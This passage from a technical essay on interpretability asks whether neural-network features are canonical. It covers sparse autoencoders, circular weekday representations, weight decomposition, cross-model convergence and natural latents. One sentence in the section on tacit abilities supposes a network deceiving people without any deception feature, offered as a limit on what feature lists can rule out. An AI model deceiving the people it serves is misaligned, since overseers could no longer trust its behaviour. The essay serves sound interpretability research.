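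This uniqueness holds only if the functions form a closed set, meaning that a layer never turns one of them into something the set can't express. Otherwise, $A$ is only the best linear approximation, and its eigenvalues can depend on which functions the analyst picked. Dhor and Chen also conclude that the SAE objective itself makes SAEs unstable. That doesn't rule out a unique sparse dictionary, since Peng and colleagues' theorem uses only one layer's activations, but the theorem requires an assumption about those activations that the SAE objective can't guarantee.

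The eigenvalues are also hard to interpret. From an eigenvalue of 0.5, we can tell that some quantity halves at each layer, but not what that quantity represents. Dhor and Chen tested the corresponding directions on a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. The directions predicted the effects of removing parts of the network better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object." Their test for whether two networks share a structure also failed to match two networks with the same architecture that were trained from different seeds.

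## Features that are not single directions

SAEs and the theorems about unique dictionaries both assume that a network builds its activation vectors by adding up directions, each scaled by a single number. If networks don't work this way, a method could recover a unique dictionary and still miss some of the features the network uses.

### Three separate assumptions

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, splits this picture into three assumptions. In the notation used earlier, where $f(x)$ is the activation vector, they are:

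1. Features are one-dimensional, so a single number $z_i(x)$ gives the value of feature $i$ on input $x$.
2. A linear measurement recovers that number: $z_i(x) \approx a_i \cdot f(x)$ for some direction $a_i$.
3. The activation vector is the sum over all the features: $f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i$.

People often treat the sum as a consequence of the other two assumptions, but a small example shows that it isn't. Suppose a network represents animals in a plane, with size along $(1,0)$ and furriness along $(0,1)$. An elephant is large and not furry, at $(0.8,-0.6)$, and a bear is large and furry, at $(0.6,0.8)$. On a text about an elephant, the activation vector is $(0.8,-0.6)$. Measuring it along the four directions gives 0.8 for size, −0.6 for furriness, 1 for "elephant" and 0 for "bear", all of which are correct. But adding up the four features gives

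$$0.8\,(1,0) - 0.6\,(0,1) + 1\,(0.8,-0.6) + 0\,(0.6,0.8) = (1.6,-1.2),$$

which is twice the activation vector. The two attributes alone would give the right sum, and so would the two animals alone. Halving all four strengths would also fix the sum, but the strengths would then no longer be the numbers that the rest of the network reads.

The network may well use both the animal features and the attribute features. One part might look up facts about elephants, while another needs only furriness to predict that somebody with allergies will sneeze. Bushnaq's example has a thousand animals and fifty attributes. Describing that network in terms of animals leaves a thousand small connections to explain for anything that depends on size, and describing it in terms of attributes leaves fifty for every fact about elephants.

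If each text mentioned only one animal, an SAE would favour latents for the compounds (the animals), as with the coloured shapes. Its dictionary might be unique and reconstruct every vector perfectly, but it would have no latent for furriness.

Some researchers object that the attributes are the real units, since this network cannot represent an elephant apart from an elephant's usual attributes. Bushnaq replies that parts of the network still respond to that combination of attributes, and that a description in attributes alone would make those parts very hard to recognise. The example shows only that the sum assumption can fail while the other two hold. It is unclear how often this happens in trained networks.

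### Days of the week on a circle

The assumption that features are one-dimensional has a better-studied counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) allow a feature to have several coordinates and define when it can be split into simpler features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. Their examples of reducible features are the latitude and longitude of a place, which might be independent, and breeds of dog, which exclude one another.

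Now suppose a network places the days of the week on a circle, with day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The two coordinates of a day on the circle aren't independent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0. Rotating the axes adds the same angle to every day's position and leaves the circle unchanged. The first axis could point at Monday, at Thursday or halfway between two days, and the circle gives no reason to prefer any of these choices. The plane might therefore be canonical even though its axes are not.

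Engels and colleagues searched for such planes using the latents of existing SAEs. An SAE is more likely to represent a circle with many latents that point in similar directions than with only two, because two latents would both have to be active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The team therefore grouped GPT-2 latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and scored how close each result came to being irreducible. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked among the top 28 of 1,000, and each showed its items in order around a circle. The team found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

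They then tested whether larger models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In each model, they moved the activation vector for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model that has them can't necessarily use them.

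### Reading the circle without calculating on it

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle, as one does on a clock. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying part of the activation vector from one prompt to another at layer 18. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. When it was copied from months questions into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never answered with a month. The circle of months for the answer also can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model has already worked out the answer.

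The addition itself uses circular features, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months. Just 28 neurons in that layer perform much of the addition, whether the problem involves months, weekdays, hours or ordinary numbers. The interventions by Engels and colleagues therefore show that a model reads the day or month from its circular representation, but not that it does the addition in that representation.

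### A ring or seven spokes

The argument that the plane has no special axes also depends on the network treating the circle as continuous. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give evidence that it does. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. The team fitted a curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, a layer close to the output. They then moved activation vectors from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

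Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's predictions smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line instead made them jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's predictions than straight-line distances did (0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages, which lie on an open curve).

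In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the smoothness depends on the layer. When they moved vectors around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also found that small changes to the vector affected later layers least in seven narrow regions, one per day, that extend outwards from the centre like spokes.

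If the gaps between the spokes meant something, some inputs should land there. Gupta and colleagues tried three kinds:

- **Times of day.** Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" shifts the vector towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by between one and two hours.
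- **Uncertainty between two days.** Vectors for sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved inwards along one day's spoke, not across the gap.
- **Ordinary web text.** The vectors for each day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

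Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the model's predictions of the weekday names, though a weaker version remained when those words were excluded. The evidence from web text is harder to explain away, and I think the case against a continuous weekday ring is now stronger than the case for it.

This weakens the original argument about axes. If the network treats seven directions in the plane specially, a dictionary with one latent for each day would fit well, and rotating that dictionary would worsen the fit. The plane still adds the order of the days, which appears only in the angles between those directions. But days are an unfavourable case for continuity because there are only seven. The argument could still hold for colour or temperature, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

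### Curved features in a sparse dictionary

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, still treat activation vectors as sums, but without assuming that features are one-dimensional. Each active feature contributes a point on its own curve or surface, and these points add up to the activation vector. If each curve or surface is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual linear picture.

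An SAE can represent a curved feature with a small group of latents that are active together and span the subspace containing the curve, or it can tile the curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that five types of SAE all did something in between, using many more latents than the curves have dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

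They suggest that this could explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since many tilings of the same curve are equally good. But this can't be the whole explanation for a simple circle, because rotating evenly spaced latents still leaves nearly all of them with a match at 0.7, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial plane. The explanation is more plausible for features that occupy many dimensions, where the latents leave larger gaps. It would also fit the finding that unstable latents can lie in stable subspaces.

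A plane or curve is likewise better determined than a direction inside it, but the analyst still has to decide which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by decoder similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by which latents are active together worked much better, but Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

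### Abilities without a feature

Smith's main argument against the strong feature hypothesis is that a network can behave as though it knew something without containing a separate item that stands for it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such representations tacit. The alternatives described so far all assume that the activation vector contains such an item.

A chess program that makes only legal knight moves might contain an explicit statement of the rule. But it would also need a mechanism to apply the rule, and if that mechanism worked by consulting another statement, it would need a further mechanism to apply that one. At some point, a mechanism must produce legal moves without consulting a statement. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because a long search favoured it. The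 preference is stored somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only as the whole course of the search.

Researchers can find a sum such as 14 in Llama's activation vector, but the model's ability to add lies in the weights of the neurons that produce the sum. Listing every sum the model represents would not explain how it adds.

Even a perfect list of a network's features could not rule out deception, because a network might deceive people without having a feature for deception, just as a bacterium acts in ways that help it reproduce without representing that goal. This limits what a list of features can cover, but it does not make the features arbitrary or dependent on the analyst. A chess program that follows some rules tacitly could still have one correct set of features for the positions of the pieces.

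### Regions of activation space

Another proposal, the polytope lens, replaces directions with regions of activation space. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in that space and outputs zero on the other. Many neurons cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. For example, a layer that applies one ReLU to $x$ and another to $y$ has four regions. It sends $(x,y)$ to itself when both are positive, to $(0,y)$ when only $y$ is positive, to $(x,0)$ when only $x$ is positive, and to $(0,0)$ when neither is.

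These regions are much better determined than dictionary directions. The weights fix every boundary, so there is no dictionary to train, and the regions don't depend on a random seed or penalty setting. Rotating the activation vectors and adjusting the next layer to match rotates the regions too.

But there are far too many regions to study one by one, so the proposal uses a clustering algorithm to group similar ones, and the result again depends on the analyst's choices. Each region also corresponds to a combination of features. Photographs of ducks on sunny days might share a region, but that region would not represent "duck" and "sunny" separately, much as the "blue square" latent does not represent "blue" separately.

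Their experiments gave mixed support. In an image classifier, there were slightly more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference was more robust in later layers. They also expected that scaling up an activation vector would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense, but the class often changed where they were sparse. Many directions kept a single meaning across a large number of regions, which supports treating directions as features. The exact boundaries exist only for activation functions like ReLU, and many language models use smooth ones.

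### Components of the weights

If some abilities exist only in the weights, one could break up the weights instead. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W \approx u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots + u_Cv_C^\top.$$

Component $c$ measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. In the animal example, a component used to recall facts about elephants could read the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$, and one used to predict allergies could read $(0,1)$. Both could appear in the same decomposition, because the directions that components read don't have to add up to the activation vector.

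The sum alone doesn't determine the components, so further conditions are necessary. For example, if $W$ leaves every vector in a plane unchanged, then any two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane give a valid decomposition, with $u_c = v_c$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the splitting into these simple pieces, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a language model with 67 million parameters. They train the components so that each input needs as few of them as possible, and so that removing any combination of the components it doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination.

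This condition should prevent the method from splitting one general mechanism into many narrow copies, one for each kind of input. Suppose it made a thousand such copies and marked only one as necessary at a time. Removing all the others would do no harm. But the network must also work when only some are removed, and the remaining copies would then add their outputs and spoil the result.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method between half and four times its original number of components. It always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. For comparison, they also looked at transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate a layer's computation, and found that the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

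The number of components is stable, but the components themselves vary between runs with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with the most similar one from a run with another seed, then averaged the similarities.

| What they compared across seeds | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that components write ($u_c$) | 0.48 |
| Directions that components read ($v_c$) | 0.52 |
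| Whole components | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders with their usual training | 0.81 |

The similarity of two components is the product of the similarities of their two directions, so the figure for whole components makes their agreement look worse than it is. All three figures are well above those for untrained components (0.13, 0.13 and 0.01). But ordinary transcoders agree far more by this measure.

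Training may have failed to find the best decomposition. The components don't fully meet the condition they were trained to meet, since an adversary that takes more steps than were used in training can still wreck the output by removing supposedly unnecessary components. Bushnaq and colleagues also think there may be many equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one.

A weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activation vectors to narrow them down. It ties each weight component to one latent of a sparse dictionary, so that the component operates only when the latent is active, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's final predictions. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model judging these components picked out the example that didn't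 belong 62% of the time, compared with 20%, no better than guessing, for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. This is good evidence that the components are easier to interpret, but not that they are unique. The latents are much like an SAE's, so any arbitrariness in them carries over to the weight components.

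## Whether separately trained networks converge

Convergence between separately trained networks would be another argument for canonical features. Networks with different starting weights, architectures and training data have little in common except the world their data describe. If they still learn the same features, that shared world is a plausible explanation, and the features would not depend on one network or on the analyst's settings.

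Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*, which holds that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, appear across different models. The best examples come from the early layers of image networks, many of which have units that detect edges and curves. But such detectors are close to the most efficient way to encode small patches of a photograph, so it isn't surprising that many networks learn them. There is less evidence for higher-level features such as dogs. Researchers also tend to notice the units they recognise, so they can easily leave out a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, which may have no counterpart in another network.

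### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same events, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, so a network that models either kind of data well enough has to recover the structure of those events.

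They expect convergence to increase as networks grow, for three reasons. Each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that are good enough for all the tasks. Larger networks can compute more functions, so if there is a single best solution, two large networks may both reach it, while two small ones can only approximate it in different ways. Finally, larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which narrows the range of solutions they are likely to find.

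Huh and colleagues found that image models that performed well on a standard set of tasks had representations more similar to each other than those of weaker models. They then compared image models with language models by giving the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations resembled those of the image models.

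Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses can capture different information, which may limit how similar two representations can become. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that their mathematical argument excludes this limit by assuming that each sensor maps events to observations one to one, so that no information is lost.

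### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains summaries that are useful for predicting many other things, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all one needs to predict how it will move the rest of a machine.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure of expressing its concepts in another agent's terms. A latent here is an unobserved variable in an agent's model of the world, and has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

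- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the two observations are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** each observation determines $\Lambda$ by itself, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains them with a different latent, $\Lambda'$, which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda$ is then a function of $\Lambda'$. Mediation requires $\Lambda'$ to capture everything the two observations have in common, and that includes $\Lambda$, because either observation is enough to work it out. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second agent could always use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent, so $\Lambda$ must be a function of each.

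For example, suppose the two observations are separate batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Given the bias, the first batch provides no further information about the second, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch gives an estimate of the bias accurate to about 0.03, so redundancy holds approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell also consider a cruder summary, whether heads or tails was the majority in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always guess this correctly, and their average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The approximate version of the theorem then implies that knowing any latent that makes the two batches independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

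Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common. It also concerns what information a latent carries, not how a network encodes it. A network could store the temperature of a gas along one direction, around a curve or in some complicated nonlinear code, and the theorem would apply equally to all three. So natural latents could at most explain why networks represent the same things, not why they would use matching directions.

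### What similarity scores measure

Separately trained networks often have different numbers of neurons, with no obvious correspondence between them. Researchers therefore usually compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. Huh and colleagues use the inner product

$$K(i,j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j),$$

which is large when the network gives inputs $i$ and $j$ similar activation vectors. Each network yields a table with one number for every pair of inputs, and a similarity score compares the two tables.

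Applying a rotation $Q$ to all of a network's activation vectors leaves its table of pairwise similarities unchanged, since $Qf(x_i) \cdot Qf(x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$. Two networks can therefore have the same distances between inputs without sharing any axes, so de Varda and colleagues needed the rotation test to detect shared axes.

If the match were perfect, this invariance to rotation would matter less than it seems to. When two sets of vectors have all the same distances, some rotation, perhaps with a reflection and a shift, turns one set into the other. Leaving the shift aside, if $Az(x)$ describes the first network, then $QAz(x)$ describes the second, where $Q$ is the rotation and any reflection. The two networks would then have the same features, with the same strengths $z(x)$, along different directions. Real networks match only partially, though, and what a partial match implies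 depends on the score.

Two scores are especially common. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is roughly the correlation between the two tables after centring, and it depends mostly on the directions in which the activation vectors vary most. The mutual nearest-neighbour score instead finds the $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(i)$ of each input in networks $A$ and $B$, and measures their average overlap:

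$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Sharing neighbours is a much weaker property than sharing distances. One network might place people's ages along a straight line and another along a gentle curve. Every age could have the same neighbours in both, but "older" would be a single direction in the first network, while in the second its direction would change along the curve.

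### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. If both networks' activations are independent random numbers, with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as inputs. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

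To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers, and again take the highest. They repeat this many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right),$$

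which is zero for anything that chance could easily produce and 1 for a perfect match.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$ stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to distances between close neighbours showed no alignment. They therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

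The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is a much weaker trend, but it is still positive. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that calibrated CKA still rises with language-model size in both the middle and final layers when using the preprocessing from Huh and colleagues. The paper treats global convergence as an open question.

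### Relations without distances

CKA depends on the whole arrangement of inputs and on numerical similarities, while the nearest-neighbour score depends on small regions and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, each network's tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share.

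After calibration, this score also rose with model capability, and all 204 pairs of models scored above chance. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score across those pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that networks converge in their relational structure at local and global scales.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length. If the lengths are $D_A$ and $D_B$, after adjusting for each network's overall scale, the weight is

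$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

This $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is, and smaller values are stricter.

| $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter comparisons also flattened the trend with capability. Better models agree more about which inputs are related, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those inputs are. The disagreement about distances is moderate. The neighbour scores in the table are roughly what we would expect if the two networks' lengths for shared links differed by about 17% on average. Scores near zero at the strictest settings mean only that the distances aren't nearly identical, so they could still be related.

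The spanning tree is also a more local measure than its name suggests, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A high correlation with the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising. The results are stronger evidence that networks share neighbourhoods than that they share relations between distant groups of inputs.

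### What counts as a neighbour

In a set of 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1%, so some may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. For one image model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small collection may contain only one other car to match a picture of a car, so it is the nearest neighbour in both networks. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image model and a caption about the same make for a language model.

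Some decline is expected, because matching ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the collapse to this. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same change. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% of neighbours at every size, agreement between image and language models also stayed stable. The two kinds of model evidently share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, which Koepke and colleagues liken to the separate perceptual worlds, or Umwelten, of different animals.

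More detailed captions only partly close the gap between language models and image models. On a set of labelled photographs, agreement between the two rose with caption length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. The similarity in how a language model and an image model rank all the distances between pictures reached only 51 to 58% of the similarity between image models. But six language models ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

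Researchers disagree about whether image and language models become more alike as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models fall below the original trend when capability is measured by reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that the trend continues as long as the image captions are clean and informative, though image and language models still agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for noise in the captions changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale.

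Neighbour scores might also miss some of what networks share. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions from one input's representation to another's, rather than the representations' positions, and finds that these directions are largely preserved across 44 image and language models. They are more relevant to the linear representation hypothesis than neighbour scores are, since arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" uses differences between vectors.

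For someone who studies language models, the high agreement among them matters more than their limited agreement with image models, because it gives findings about one language model a reasonable chance of applying to another. But a similarity score doesn't separate what the models share into individual features, so this agreement doesn't provide a common list of them.

### How a linear match can force neurons to match

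In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, networks with similar layers must also have matching neurons. The name comes from the principle that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two solutions are more alike. Huh and colleagues give essentially the same principle as their first reason for convergence.

Let $z$ be a layer's vector before the ReLU, so that the next layer receives $W\,\text{ReLU}(z) + b$. Two networks match weakly at this layer if multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant vector turns the first network's $z$ into the second's on every input, without losing information. They match strongly if their neurons correspond one to one, apart from order and scale.

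By the first theorem, two networks that match weakly at two adjacent layers must match strongly at the earlier layer if their neurons are "used". A neuron is used if its input is negative on some task inputs and positive on others, and the next layer reads its output.

The proof for ReLU networks relies on the kink in each neuron's output, which is flat while the neuron's input is negative and rises once the input passes zero. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant can stretch or tilt the graph, but can't straighten a kink or move it to a different input.

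Take a network with two neurons, whose inputs are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a second network whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so that its neurons have inputs

$$u_1 = 0.71\,(z_1 + z_2), \qquad u_2 = 0.71\,(z_2 - z_1).$$

Before the ReLU, the two layers match weakly. If $z_2$ stays at 2 while $z_1$ rises from −1 through 0 to 1, the first neuron's output in the first network goes 0, 0, 1, with a kink at $z_1 = 0$. In the second network, $u_1$ goes from 0.71 to 2.12 and $u_2$ from 2.12 to 0.71. Both stay positive, so ReLU doesn't change them and the outputs are linear in $z_1$. No matrix can turn these straight lines into the first network's kinked one. If the first network's next layer uses the kink, the two next layers can't match.

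For both layers to match, the second network must have kinks at the same inputs as the first. It must therefore have a neuron whose input crosses zero exactly when $z_1$ does, and the only linear quantities that do so are multiples of $z_1$. The same is true for every other used neuron. If reaching a given accuracy on the task requires at least $m$ used neurons in a layer of $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the first network's neurons must have a match.

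A second set of theorems assumes only a weak match at the final layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others do, the neurons one layer earlier must also match, then those in the layer before that, and so on. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Exceptions exist but have probability zero if the weights are picked at random from a continuous range.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

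In transformers, the theorems imply that units match inside the attention mechanism and the MLPs, but only weakly in the residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues measured their small advantage for native axes. The main theorems cover only ReLU and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, though Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to other activation functions that language models use.

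Minimality is harder to judge. Large networks often keep working after researchers remove many of their weights, which suggests they are highly redundant. Yamins and Nayebi reply that minimality concerns the number of neurons the task needs in each layer, not the number of weights, and that a network can have redundant weights while using most of its neurons. They also point out that larger language models continue to predict text better, so the extra capacity is evidently useful. But this doesn't show that any particular layer needs most of its neurons. Testing this would require narrowing a layer, retraining the model and checking whether its performance falls, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest experiments of this kind.

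The theorems also concern networks that solve the same task, but language models from different companies learn from different mixtures of text and then go through different further training. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish convergence on the same task from the Platonic hypothesis, which is about different tasks in the same world, and they expect less alignment across different tasks.

Matches between real networks also aren't exact. Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions in which small differences between layers still force most neurons to match closely. How small the differences must be depends on constants that nobody has calculated for a real network, so the guaranteed fraction of matching neurons could be zero. Brown and colleagues separately trained image classifiers whose neurons matched poorly, so ordinary training doesn't always bring networks close enough for most neurons to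 match.

I think the theorems make shared neurons more plausible inside MLPs, but give no strong reason to expect them in today's language models. Even if neurons matched across networks, they could still be polysemantic.

### Shared data and shared architecture

If networks do converge, the cause might be the world itself, but it might also be the people who produced the training data. People choose what to photograph, and they use cameras built to record the light that humans see. They write about subjects they care about, using human categories. An image model and a language model could both represent dogs because people photograph and write about dogs, rather than because every intelligent system would treat dogs as a category.

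Networks may converge on human-like features because current datasets are narrow. If they learned from satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else, they might converge on something less human. But even these data would reflect human choices, because people designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. A better test would compare networks trained on data from very different instruments and scales, with little human selection in common. Comparisons of image and language models can't settle whether human selection explains the convergence, because both kinds of training data come from people.

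Networks may also be similar because of their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score isn't by itself evidence that networks have learned the same things about the world. This doesn't prove that the similarity between trained networks is left over from before training, since they could have lost one kind of similarity and gained another.

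In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), architectural family predicted alignment better than training organisation or data source. Words on related topics clustered together reliably in three of the four models, but synonyms with little surface resemblance did so in only one. This pattern is more consistent with networks learning which words tend to occur together than with their all learning the same deeper concepts.

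### Whether natural summaries depend on the observer

A related objection to natural latents is that Wentworth and Lorell assume both agents divide the world into the same observations, and the choice of division can determine which latents are natural. For example, a coin's bias is approximately natural when the observations are two batches of 1,000 flips, but not when they are two single flips, because one flip reveals too little about the bias to satisfy the redundancy condition.

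Physics has a similar problem. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas, whose temperature one can estimate from any sizeable part of it. But to define the entropy of a classical gas by counting states, physicists must first coarse-grain it, which means grouping its possible microscopic states into cells and treating the states in each cell as equivalent. The laws governing the particles do not fix the size of the cells, and different groupings can give different large-scale quantities. An observer with other instruments, or one that lived at another scale, might therefore find other summaries natural.

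Defenders of natural abstractions can accept this without conceding that the summaries are arbitrary. Once the observations are fixed, whether they have a natural latent is a fact about the world. Many latents also stay the same when the division changes greatly. For example, any two large batches of flips reveal the coin's bias, however one selects them, and any two sizeable parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature.

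Wentworth also gives the example of people who have never seen snow. They probably have no concept of it, but would quickly recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. On this view, the environment determines which concepts are available, and an observer's situation determines which of them it learns. This seems the most defensible version of the hypothesis, but it no longer implies that all capable systems will have the same features, because two systems would share features only where their situations overlap.

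Current language models all learn from human writing, so their training data overlaps heavily. This is a good practical reason to expect them to share many features with one another and with people, whether or not those features reflect the structure of the world itself. The reason is weaker for future systems that learn mainly from simulations or their own experiments.

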